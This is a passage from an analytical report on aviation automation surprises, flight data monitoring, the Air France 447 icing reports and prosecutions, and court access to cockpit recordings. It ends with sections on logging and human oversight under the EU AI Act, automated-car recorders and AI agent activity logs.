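| A pilot disconnects the autopilot soon after a mode change | The aircraft began an unwanted climb or descent | The pilot had planned to fly by hand |
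| A pilot pushes or pulls against the autopilot | The pilot did not know what the autopilot was trying to do, as at Nagoya | The pilot reacted briefly to turbulence |

A simple detector for the first two patterns could work as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and an airline would have to adjust them using flights on which crews reported a surprise.

1. Select flights with at least one sample a second of the vertical mode, vertical speed, selected altitude and autopilot status.
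2. Find each change of vertical mode that occurred with the autopilot on and the aircraft more than 1,000 feet above the ground.
3. Search the next 15 seconds for a response, meaning that a pilot disconnected the autopilot or selected another vertical mode.
4. Keep the case if the vertical speed changed by at least 500 feet per minute before the response, and at least half of that change disappeared within 20 seconds after it.
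5. Drop the case if a pilot selected a new altitude in the meantime or the collision avoidance system ordered a manoeuvre.
6. Send the remaining cases to the gatekeeper, who asks the crew what they had expected.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when the mode changes, and its rate of descent increases to 2,200. The pilot disconnects the autopilot eight seconds after the mode change, and 15 seconds later the rate is down to 1,300. The detector would flag this flight because the rate fell by 900 feet per minute, which is 75% of the 1,200 increase.

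The software would also flag a crew that began a faster descent at a controller's request and stopped when the controller withdrew it. A pilot demonstrating a mode to a trainee could produce the same data. If the aircraft does not record button presses, the software may misclassify an automatic mode change as a pilot's response.

The detector's misses are more serious, because it depends on a pilot reacting and so cannot find mode confusion that the crew never notice. It would have missed the steep descent of Air Inter 148, because the crew did not react to it. On Asiana 214, it might have detected the unwanted climb, because the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, but not his later trust in the autothrottle.

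A second detector could measure how long the speed stays below its selected value while the autothrottle is engaged and the engines are idling. It might find flights on which a crew came close to repeating the Amsterdam accident without knowing it. However, a crew that noticed the low speed but was slow to correct it would produce the same data.

### Searching for unusual flights

Threshold events cover only the problems an analyst has anticipated, so NASA researchers have developed algorithms that compare flights with one another and pick out the unusual ones.

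In 2009 Suratna Budalakoti, Ashok Srivastava and Matthew Otey published sequenceMiner, an algorithm that compares the order in which cockpit switches change on different flights. To score the similarity of two flights, it finds the longest series of changes that both share in the same order, allowing for gaps, and divides its length by the geometric mean of the two full lengths. If one crew operated switches in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order A, C, B, D, the longest shared series has three changes, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The algorithm groups similar flights and identifies which switch changes are missing or out of place in the outliers. It found events significant for safety in data from a fleet of airliners.

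Switch positions alone do not show how the aircraft responded. In 2010 Santanu Das and colleagues at NASA published a method that combines two measures of similarity between flights, one for switches and modes and one for continuous quantities such as speed. A flight is treated as anomalous if it resembles few others. This suits the study of automation because a mode may be unusual only at a particular speed or height.

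In a 2015 study, Lishuai Li and colleagues compared the NASA method with their own clustering method and with ordinary threshold events, using data from 365 Boeing 777 flights and 25,519 Airbus A320 flights. Both algorithms found operationally significant anomalies that the threshold events missed. The NASA method was more sensitive to switches and modes, while the clustering method did better with continuous measurements.

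However, these studies tested whether a flight was unusual and did not establish whether its pilots were confused. NASA has also released data on almost 100,000 approaches in which experts labelled three kinds of anomaly: flying too fast, flying too high, and extending the flaps late. Researchers can use these labels to test whether an algorithm finds a fast approach, but they would need flights whose pilots had described what they believed to test for mode confusion.

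An algorithm that searches for rare behaviour can also miss common misunderstandings. If most crews misunderstand a mode in the same way, their flights will resemble one another and look normal, and the algorithm might instead flag a crew that understood the mode.

### What pilots report

In the United States, pilots can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The reports often cover events too minor for an official investigation, and pilots can use them to explain what they expected and when they realised they were wrong.

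In the mid-1990s Sanjay Vakil, John Hansman and colleagues at MIT identified 184 reports of problems with mode awareness in this database. About three-quarters involved the aircraft's vertical path and the rest its horizontal path. This fits the accidents at Strasbourg and Nagoya, where the crews misunderstood vertical modes. But the reports cannot show how often such problems occur, because nobody knows how many pilots had one and did not report it.

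A survey can give a rough estimate of how often automation surprises pilots. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts questioned a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who experienced about three automation surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

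Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts attributed them to the complexity of the system and its displays rather than to errors in pilots' thinking. The link with long duty periods suggests that fatigue also plays a part. The estimate of three a year relies on pilots' memory and leaves out any misunderstanding the pilot never discovered.

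De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* used field survey data to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first attributes it to the individual pilot's thinking, for example too much trust in the automation and too little monitoring. In the second, pilots and automation handle information together, and a surprise occurs when new evidence no longer fits the pilot's reasonable but incomplete account of events. The data fitted the second explanation well, which is useful support, but survey answers come from the pilots themselves, who can describe how a situation made sense to them much more easily than what they failed to monitor.

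#### How many alerts would be real?

The survey allows a rough check on the detector described above. An airline with 1,000 pilots who each make 400 flights a year, two to a cockpit, operates 200,000 flights a year. If each pilot has three surprises a year, and no two happen on the same flight, 3,000 of those flights would include one.

Suppose the detector finds 30% of these and also flags 2% of the other flights:

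- Genuine surprises: 0.30 × 3,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.02 × 197,000 = 3,940

Fewer than one alert in five would be genuine, and the gatekeeper would have about 13 crews to contact every day. If the airline reduced the false alarm rate to 0.2%, there would be 394 false alarms, and about 70% of alerts would be genuine.

Even then, only the crew could tell the alerts apart. EASA lists linking flight data with incident reports as a useful feature of monitoring software, subject to confidentiality rules. Searching both sources can uncover unreported events in the flight data and, in the reports, crew confusion on flights that stayed within the monitoring limits.

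### The icing reports before Air France 447

Air France and Airbus both had reports of iced speed probes before June 2009, and French courts later examined how the two companies had handled those reports. The BEA described a system that collected much information about the probes but did not establish what crews were doing when the probes failed.

The French regulator had already asked Airbus for changes between 1999 and 2001, after several events on Airbus aircraft. Airbus added memory items to the unreliable airspeed procedure and replaced some of the probes. The regulator and Airbus provisionally closed the matter in October 2001.

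Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 cases on A330s and A340s in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes in cruise. Nine of these occurred in 2008. Airbus found that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed in every case, and it continued to classify the failure as "major". This classification assumed that crews had a procedure and were trained to use it, and it meant that Airbus did not have to notify EASA of each case.

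At Air France the last year went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2008 | An Air France aircraft temporarily loses its airspeed readings at high altitude, the airline's first such case |
| July 2008 | Air France starts reporting these events to Airbus |
| September and October 2008 | Air France asks Airbus about the cause and possible remedies |
| 6 November 2008 | Air France sends its A330 and A340 pilots a note about six events |
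| December 2008 | Airbus presents 17 cases to EASA and proposes keeping a newer probe optional |
| 30 March 2009 | EASA tells the French regulator that it will not make the change mandatory |
| 15 April 2009 | Airbus tells Air France that the newer probe appears to perform much better |
| 27 April 2009 | Air France starts the process of replacing the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet |
| 19 May 2009 | Air France closes its special monitoring of the problem |
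| 26 May 2009 | The first new probes arrive |
| 30 May 2009 | Air France modifies the first aircraft |
| 1 June 2009 | Flight 447 crashes with the older probes |

Air France captains filed nine reports between May 2008 and March 2009. Seven mentioned the stall warning, and two of the captains pointed out that the failure could be destabilising, partly because the crew had to make sense of so much at once. The airline's safety staff discussed the events at weekly meetings, analysed the recorded data from some of the flights and interviewed most of the pilots.

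The data analysis included a check on whether the crews had lost control of the flight path, and they had not. The pilots' accounts also suggested no immediate danger, so in autumn 2008 Air France concluded that the events did not immediately affect safety. The BEA's description of this work does not mention any check on whether the crews had carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure.

Air France asked Airbus about the procedure. Airbus answered that crews should follow it but use the memory items only if safety was at risk, which it said was not the case in cruise. The November note to pilots described the events and gave four general recommendations, but did not repeat the procedure or explain when to use it.

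The airline also had a simulator exercise for the procedure, and both copilots of Flight 447 had completed it within the previous six months. But the exercise set the fault shortly after take-off, with the normal flight control law still active and no fault messages. Pilots told the BEA that it involved little or no surprise. In cruise, a crew would have to recognise the same fault from very different symptoms.

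#### Why nobody noticed the missing procedure

The BEA reported that the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought the existence of a procedure reduced the risk, as long as the aircraft did not depart significantly from their flight paths. They focused their remedies on the probes. Their reasoning was circular, because the failure was acceptable only if crews could be relied on to manage it, and the organisations treated safe outcomes as evidence that crews were using the procedure.

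The BEA concluded that the crews in its 13 earlier cases had not used the procedure, relying partly on three signs in the recorded data. The procedure required pilots to switch off the flight directors, but the bars had reappeared by themselves, which suggested that nobody had done so. It also required them to disconnect the autothrust and set the thrust by hand, but in most cases the thrust had stayed locked at its last setting for several dozen seconds or the autothrust had remained on. No crew had tried to set the recommended pitch of 5 degrees.

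An airline could have programmed these three signs as a monitoring event. The software would have needed to detect a sudden drop in measured speed during cruise, then check the flight directors, thrust and pitch over the next minute. Missing data would have limited it, since the aircraft did not record all three speeds and some did not record the stall warning. Crews' accounts would have helped show why they had not used the procedure.

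No single airline had many cases to examine, however. Only four of the 13 flights that the BEA studied were from Air France. If half of all crews would use the procedure, the chance that none of four crews used it would be 0.5⁴, or one in 16, which an airline could reasonably attribute to luck. For 13 crews, the chance would be 0.5¹³, or about one in 8,200, so pooling the flights would have given much stronger evidence that the procedure was failing.

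The crew reports were incomplete as well. When Air France searched its flight data after the accident, it found six more events that no captain had reported to the safety department, or 40% of the 15 known events. The captains had written entries for maintenance staff, but these described the symptoms only partly or not at all. The French regulator was receiving about 7,000 crew reports from Air France, and the BEA found that the number and uneven severity of reports made it hard to pick out the important ones.

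Discovering earlier that crews were not using the procedure might not have saved Flight 447. All 13 crews had kept control without it, so Air France and Airbus might have judged the omission harmless. They might instead have rewritten the procedure or moved the simulator exercise to cruise altitude, as Air France did in summer 2009.

The BEA recommended that EASA require analysis of in-service events for operational and human factors, and that the French regulator improve the quality of crew reports. EASA's test pilots later re-examined the blockage of several probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed its classification as "major". Because the pilots were forewarned, as in other such tests, this is weak evidence about whether airline crews would recognise the fault.

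## Who may use recordings in court

Air France captains reported iced speed probes to their airline's safety staff in 2008 and 2009. In May 2026 a French appeal court convicted the airline of manslaughter, partly because of how it had handled those reports. A pilot might reasonably ask whether an incident report, or a remark on the cockpit voice recorder, could also be used as evidence against the person who made it.

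Much of the evidence about what crews believe depends on pilots accepting microphones in the cockpit, speaking freely to investigators and reporting their own mistakes. They do so on the understanding that nobody will use the material against them. According to a note in Annex 13, people may stop disclosing information openly to investigators if it reaches disciplinary or criminal proceedings. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, describes pilots as willing participants in investigations whose sole objective is prevention.

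Courts and bereaved families also have a strong claim to the recordings. A safety report does not assign blame, so relatives who want to know whether anyone was at fault have to go to court, and a court without the recordings is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Pilots' reputations can depend on them too, because dead pilots cannot reply if a company blames them. A representative of families bereaved by the Air Algérie 5017 crash accused the operator, Swiftair, of trying to blame the pilots, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

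### What the rules protect

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 lists records that the investigating country may release only for accident investigation. A designated authority, often a court, can make an exception if the case for disclosure outweighs the harm it could do, at home or abroad, to that investigation or to future ones.

Since 2016 an appendix to Annex 13 has described how to apply the test. If someone wants a record for legal proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that a material fact cannot be established without it. The authority then weighs factors such as why the record was made, whether conditions could limit its use, and whether it points to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

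In the European Union, Article 14 of Regulation 996/2010 contains a similar test and adds that a court may release only the data strictly necessary. The two sets of rules differ in what they cover:

| Material | Annex 13, paragraph 5.12 | EU Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice and image recordings | Accident investigation only | Safety investigation only |
| Statements to investigators | Accident investigation only | Safety investigation only |
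| Investigators' analysis and opinions | Accident investigation only | Safety investigation only |
| Raw flight data | Not listed | Investigation, airworthiness or maintenance, unless anonymous or disclosed under secure procedures |
| Incident reports | Not listed | Any purpose that improves aviation safety |

Speech and testimony, the best evidence of what a pilot believed, therefore have stronger protection than the data on what the aircraft did. This makes sense because a pilot who expects a judge to listen may say less, while an FDR records the same values regardless. As a result, a court can more easily learn which mode was active than which mode the crew thought was active.

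Annex 19, ICAO's annex on safety management, covers information that airlines and regulators collect to find hazards before an accident, including voluntary incident reports and monitoring data. Countries must not let anyone use protected information in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings against staff or organisations unless an exception applies. One exception applies when the facts reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. Another allows the information to be released when justice requires it and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future reporting. Once an official accident investigation begins, the Annex 13 rules apply to the investigation's records instead.

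Under a separate EU regulation from 2014, member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only because someone reported them. However, national criminal law takes precedence over this rule, so a pilot who reports a mistake could still be prosecuted.

In the United States, the NTSB publishes only a transcript of a cockpit recording. A party to a lawsuit can obtain the audio only if a judge has examined it in private and decided that the party cannot have a fair trial with the transcript alone. The judge must then restrict use of the audio to that case.

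US law also bars lawyers from using any part of the NTSB's accident report in a civil suit for damages. In practice, the ban covers the board's analysis and its statement of probable cause, while its investigators' factual reports are usually admissible. After Asiana 214, for example, a passenger suing Boeing could have shown a jury the recorded autothrottle modes, but not the NTSB's finding that Boeing's documentation had made a mode error more likely. The passenger would have needed an expert witness to make that argument from the same facts.

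### Shoreham: film released, statements withheld

On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter, a jet about 60 years old, crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived, and the police opened a criminal investigation alongside the safety investigation by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The aircraft had no flight recorder, but two cameras in the cockpit had filmed the flight.

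In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the police asked the High Court for material that the AAIB held. The judgment was apparently the first in England and Wales on such a request. Mr Justice Singh considered three kinds of material separately.

He refused to release what Hill had told the AAIB, and thought it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release such statements. He thought doing so would have a "serious and obvious" chilling effect on future witnesses. He also thought it would be unfair, because AAIB inspectors can compel a witness to answer and had no clear practice of warning witnesses that their answers could become evidence. The police could interview Hill themselves, with the usual warning, and had apparently done so.

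Singh released the cockpit film. The pilots' union had argued that pilots might hold back in an emergency, or stop installing cameras, if the police could obtain the footage. But the law had not required these cameras. They were fitted for leisure and private business, and someone apparently intended to broadcast the film. He did not believe that pilots with such motives would stop filming. The footage was also potentially valuable to the police because it had captured the flight as it happened.

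The police had also asked for reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition. Singh refused these requests too, for reasons he gave in a confidential annex. The police could share the film only with their experts, prosecutors and any defendants, and had to return it afterwards.

Hill's state of mind was still in dispute at the trial. According to a later High Court judgment, the jury watched the footage as a split-screen montage and heard experts on whether he had suffered cognitive impairment. Film can show what a pilot's hands did, but experts still have to infer whether he was thinking normally. The jury acquitted Hill in March 2019. The police returned the footage but kept copies, which they later accepted was a serious breach of the disclosure order.

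English courts have been stricter with coroners, who establish how someone died but do not decide criminal or civil liability. In *The Secretary of State, Regina (on The Application of) v HM Senior Coroner for Norfolk* (2016), decided on the same day as the Shoreham case, the High Court overturned a coroner's order for the cockpit voice and flight data recordings from a helicopter crash that killed four people. In 2022 the court ruled that the Shoreham coroner could not use the protected material even though the jury in an earlier case had seen it in open court, as UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* explains.

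The Shoreham ruling gave limited guidance on an airliner's voice recorder, because the judge relied heavily on the cameras in that case having been fitted voluntarily. A Scottish court ordered the release of voice and flight data recordings in 2015, but said it was not setting a precedent.

### Halifax: releasing the cockpit voices

In March 2015 an Air Canada A320 hit the ground about 740 feet short of the runway at Halifax in wind and snow. Several people were injured, and passengers sued the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others. Canada's Transportation Safety Board had reported that the autopilot was following a descent angle the crew had selected. In that mode it did not correct for wind pushing the aircraft below the intended path. Liability could therefore depend partly on what the pilots saw and expected late in the approach.

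Disputes over recordings can arise within the aviation industry as well as between the industry and bereaved families. Airbus, the manufacturer, asked a Nova Scotia judge to release the cockpit voice recording because it wanted evidence that might place more of the blame on the crew. The airline, its pilots and the safety board all opposed the request.

The judge listened to the recording in private and ordered its release. *SCC hears case on production of on board CVR following TSB investigation*, an account by the Canadian law firm AHBL, reports that he found gaps in the crew's memories that only the recording could fill. He also found that disclosure under restrictions would not unduly invade the pilots' privacy, because the important parts came from a phase of flight in which pilots should discuss only the operation of the aircraft. He found that disclosure would not discourage pilots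 from speaking, because they are professionals and courts elsewhere already release such recordings.

The case reached the country's highest court, which upheld the order by seven votes to two in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). Under the Canadian statute, a cockpit recording stays private unless the party asking for it can show that the public interest in the administration of justice outweighs the protection. The majority set out what belongs on each side:

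- For release, the judge weighs how relevant the recording is, how much it would prove, and whether the court needs it to resolve the dispute fairly.
- Against release, the judge weighs the effect on the pilots' privacy and on aviation safety, which benefits from free communication in the cockpit.

A judge must look beyond relevance, since a cockpit recording will be relevant to almost any lawsuit about a crash. The judge must also consider how important the missing evidence is and whether it can be obtained another way, for instance by using the safety board's report to refresh the pilots' memories. The majority accepted that the gaps in the Halifax pilots' evidence concerned facts central to the cause of the accident.

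Justices Côté and Brown disagreed with this reading of the judge's reasons. The judge had written twice that it was important for the court to have complete information, which comes close to the simple relevance test that the majority had rejected. He had not identified the questions that only the recording could answer. The two dissenters would have sent the request to another judge, since nobody on the Supreme Court had heard the recording.

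Their objection matters well beyond Halifax, because surviving pilots nearly always have gaps in their memories of an accident. If a judge can order a recording released without naming the gap and explaining why it affects liability, the protection will seldom prevent disclosure. A more demanding judge might ask, for example, whether the pilots could remember seeing the runway lights, and whether anything they said on the recording would show that they had seen them.

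Commercial Litigation Blog reports that the order restricted the recording to the parties and their lawyers, insurers, experts and consultants. IFALPA still deplored the decision. The restrictions keep pilots' words out of the news but allow them to be used in a lawsuit, which the bargain was meant to prevent.

### The Air France 447 prosecutions

France treats a fatal accident as a possible crime from the start, and investigating judges work in parallel with the BEA. They appoint their own experts and can obtain the recordings. When Airbus and Air France went on trial for the crash of Flight 447, the court played the cockpit recording in a closed session in October 2022.

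The case changed direction several times, according to the dates published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026):

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | Investigating judges dismiss the case |
| 12 May 2021 | An appeal chamber sends both companies to trial |
| 17 April 2023 | The trial court acquits them |
| 27 April 2023 | Prosecutors appeal |
| 29 September to 27 November 2025 | The appeal court hears the case |
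| 21 May 2026 | The appeal court convicts both companies of manslaughter |

Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) estimated that this equaled a few minutes of either company's revenue, but the families said corporate reputations were at stake.

French law makes it easier to convict a company than a person in a case like this. Since 2000, a person who indirectly causes a death has been guilty only if their fault was serious, while ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. In both cases the prosecution must also prove that the fault certainly contributed to the death. The trial court had found negligence in 2023 but acquitted the companies because it was not satisfied that this link was certain.

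The appeal court was satisfied. Both courts knew the sequence of events from the same recorders, but much of their disagreement was about what the crew would have done with better information, training and procedures, which no recorder could have shown.

#### A message naming the failure

*Les fautes retenues*, the appeal court's summary from the Cour d'appel de Paris, identifies four faults by Airbus. The one most relevant to cockpit design concerns the screen that lists fault messages. When the probes iced over, this screen displayed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not the cause. The court found that, after the first incidents in which all three probes were affected, Airbus should have added a general message that would appear within the first few seconds and explain the origin of the failure. The court held that this message would have enabled the crew to react correctly.

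The BEA had also criticised the missing information, so the court's finding that the display was poor is well supported. The claim about how the crew would have reacted is harder to support. The monitoring pilot had recognised the loss of airspeed within seconds, so he already knew much of what the message would have contained. Some crews in the BEA's comparison cases also knew this but did not use the unreliable airspeed procedure.

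The message might also have helped by giving both pilots the same explanation and directing them to a procedure while they were trying to make sense of a list of failures. The pilot flying, whose understanding at that moment is much less clear, might have stopped pulling back. This is plausible, but the recordings cannot prove it. Simulator sessions with and without the message could at least measure how often it changes what crews do.

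#### The other faults

The court also faulted Airbus for not introducing a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. It cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA thought it was already too late when the captain returned, with the aircraft at about that height. These opinions may not conflict, because an aircraft can have enough height to recover even if its crew has no realistic chance of working out how in time.

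Another fault was Airbus's decision to keep classifying the failure as "major". According to the court, the higher classification of "hazardous" would have allowed EASA to order changes to procedures and training, and to ground the aircraft. EASA's test pilots later confirmed the "major" classification, but they had been forewarned, so the court had reason not to treat their result as decisive.

Airbus's remaining fault was failing to pass on what it knew. The court wrote that "silences" and delays held up airlines' decisions about training.

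Air France was at fault because its training had not prepared the crew for what they faced and because it had not taken enough account of its captains' experiences in 2008 and 2009. The court criticised the note the airline had sent to pilots and its handling of those captains' safety reports. As a result, the airline had not given crews the information they needed to cope with the failure.

#### The companies' objections

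Both companies denied the charges. The defence argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident and had broken any causal link between it and earlier decisions by Airbus. The court found that the case file did not support this argument.

The court's ruling is compatible with the pilots having made serious mistakes. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", but the written summary describes each fault as having contributed indirectly, though certainly, to the deaths. The court had to decide whether the crew's mistakes excused the companies, and it did not have to explain each movement of the stick.

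Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and earlier submissions by prosecutors. The causal argument does seem to have been uncertain, since several sets of lawyers and judges had examined it and reached the opposite result. The objection is less persuasive about the prosecution's position, because prosecutors at the appeal had asked for the maximum fine.

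Airbus and Air France said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. It reviews whether the lower court applied the law correctly and does not rehear the evidence. If it overturned the verdict, a third full trial could follow, as a lawyer for the families acknowledged to Reuters.

The main French pilots' union, SNPL, had joined the case as a civil party. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), it welcomed the conviction and said that the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error. Danièle Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. Pilots' organisations had opposed the use of recorded evidence in the Shoreham and Halifax cases, where it could count against a pilot, but this prosecution had shifted blame away from the pilots.

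### Swiftair: a conviction without a cockpit recording

On 28 September 2026, a Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of manslaughter over the crash of Air Algérie flight 5017. The trial took place in March, according to Studio Tamani's *Crash du vol Air Algérie AH5017 au Mali* (2026). The court imposed the maximum fine of €225,000 and found that negligence in training the crew had certainly contributed to the accident, allAfrica reported.

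The court found that the captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check and that the crew had not made the refresher flights required after a period of inactivity, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026). The court also criticised Swiftair's training for icy conditions. Swiftair said that it had followed the safety regulations and that the trial should never have gone ahead because a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. The airline had ten days to appeal.

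The court could convict without a usable voice recording because training records show whether a company gave its pilots the required training, regardless of what the pilots were thinking that night.

The lack of a recording weakens the causal finding. Better training would have made the crew more likely to switch on the anti-icing and notice the falling speed. But if they had correctly judged the icing risk to be low by the rules they knew, or if the radio problem had distracted them, a refresher flight might have made no difference. A recording could have helped the court choose between these explanations, whether for or against Swiftair.

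### Does prosecution reduce reporting?

The courts that have considered a chilling effect have mostly relied on their own judgment rather than data. Singh found it obvious that witnesses would be less candid if the police could read their statements. The Halifax judge found that pilots would keep talking. In an earlier Canadian case, Ontario's appeal court pointed out that nobody had produced evidence of a chilling effect.

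In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned a take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers. Bert Ruitenberg, of the international controllers' federation, said that Dutch controllers filed half as many incident reports in the following year.

Denmark, by contrast, introduced confidential reporting in 2001, with protection from punishment except for serious misconduct. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

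Neither case isolates the effect of prosecution. The Dutch figure is a single before-and-after comparison from an organisation with an interest in the outcome, and fewer reports could partly reflect fewer incidents. Denmark's roughly 60-fold increase is far too large to come from more incidents, so reporting must have changed. But the same law also set a fine for controllers who didn't report and guaranteed them confidentiality, and there was a new system for collecting reports. Any of these could have contributed.

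Together, the two cases make it likely that fear of punishment reduces voluntary reporting by the people who could be punished. They are much weaker evidence that it changes what pilots say in the cockpit. Pilots have time to consider the legal consequences when deciding whether to file a report, but little time to do so while dealing with a stall. Fear may have more effect on calm conversation earlier in the flight, and a 25-hour recorder will capture much more of that conversation.

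The recent French convictions raise a different problem because the defendants were companies. Pilots may feel safer reporting a design fault when a court might hold the manufacturer responsible, but a company could conclude that every report it collects might be used to prove it knew about a danger. The Air France judgment gives companies some reason not to think this way, since the court punished the airline for failing to act on reports, and an airline that collected none would have an even weaker defence. A cautious lawyer might still advise safety staff to put less in writing.

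Airlines could test the effect on pilots with data they already have. Flight data monitoring can find events whether or not the crew reported them, so airlines could tell whether a drop in reports came from fewer incidents or less reporting. Before the Flight 447 crash, and so before any prosecution over it, Air France captains had reported only 60% of the known airspeed events. Crews clearly fail to report for other reasons too, such as not recognising that an event was important.

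An airline could calculate the same percentage for a common type of event before and after a prosecution, and compare the results with those of airlines in other countries. It would need about 100 events in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Approaches flown too fast or too high would provide enough events, but rare failures such as iced probes would not.

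## What logs of AI systems show about their operators

An airline can check its flight data against what its crews report, but a company that runs an AI system often has only the log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, states and actions. Investigators can usually learn from a log what the system did. They need other evidence to learn what it displayed and what its operator, the person using or supervising it, noticed and believed. Lawmakers and developers are now deciding how much of this to record.

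### The EU's logging and oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes logging duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores credit or identifies people by their faces. Four of its articles bear on logs and the people who oversee these systems:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use.
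- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that those people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

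None of these duties applies yet. Stand-alone systems were due to comply in August 2026, but in July the EU published an amending regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the law firm VdA. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date.

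Article 14 covers what the operator understands, but Article 12 doesn't require logs to record it. It lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

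Suppose such a system matches the wrong man and two police officers confirm the match. The minimum log would contain the image and the officers' names, but not necessarily the similarity score on their screens or the time each officer spent looking. Officers who compared the faces carefully and made a mistake would leave the same record as officers who trusted the computer. The careful officers might need better images, while those who trusted the computer need a different way of checking.

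A regulator could interpret Article 12 more broadly, since a deployer can hardly monitor a system without knowing when people override it. Records of the training that Article 26 requires would also help, but as in the Swiftair case, they would not show what anyone was thinking.

### The recorder in an automated car

Articles 12 and 14 do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the AI Act leaves to separate product rules. The closest equivalent to a flight recorder for cars is in UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021. The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed in a motorway lane while the driver attends to something else. The driver must take over when the system issues a "transition demand". The regulation does not cover Tesla's Autopilot, which requires constant supervision.

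A car approved under Regulation 157 must store an entry each time the system turns on or off, signals that the driver must take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. It must also store overrides, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. The record's main use is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

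A car may issue a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over, because the driver was unavailable. The car monitors signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate head movements and use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it issues a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

No standard flight recorder stores anything comparable about a pilot. However, "available" only means the driver could respond. A driver watching a film can blink and turn his head often enough to qualify. If he ignores a transition demand, the system can begin to stop the car after ten seconds. The log entries would be the same whether he had missed the demand or had seen it and believed the car would handle the problem itself.

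### What an AI agent's log holds

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools, with limited supervision. Most are built on language models, which generate text. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, described what a full activity log would contain:

- the prompts, meaning the developer's standing instructions and the user's request
- outside information given to the model, such as web pages
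- the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an action
- its actions and answers
- the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, such as safety filters
- times, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the version of the model

Logs of AI systems are in some ways much better than flight data. An agent's developer can store the model's exact inputs, whereas the BEA had to estimate which speeds had reached the flight computers of Air France 447.

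The log is a less complete record of what the user saw. It may contain the agent's full answer when the application showed only a shortened version or hid the intermediate steps behind a button. Without a recording of the screen or the exact version of the interface, investigators would have to reconstruct the display, as the BEA did.

Investigators have to infer what the user noticed from replies and approvals. Suppose an agent asks permission to run a 60-word command that deletes old files, and the user approves it 1.5 seconds later. At four words a second, the user could have read about six words. That is good evidence that the user did not read the command, but not of why. The user might have trusted the agent's summary, assumed that deleted files were recoverable, or clicked from habit after 50 harmless requests. An approval after 40 seconds would be weaker evidence of whether the user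 read the command, because the user might have been reading carefully or doing something else.

The prompt is usually the best evidence in an agent's log of what the user believed. A user who writes "delete only the duplicates" has stated an intention before the action, like a pilot who says "two and a half degrees". But most prompts leave out what the user takes for granted, and the misunderstanding is often about one of those unstated assumptions.

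#### Proposals for incident records

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight data recorder. A later draft standard for social robots covered sensor and motor data as well as the robot's control decisions. Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues also planned mock investigations in which volunteers would play accident victims, witnesses and investigators. They therefore expected investigators to need testimony as well as recorded data.

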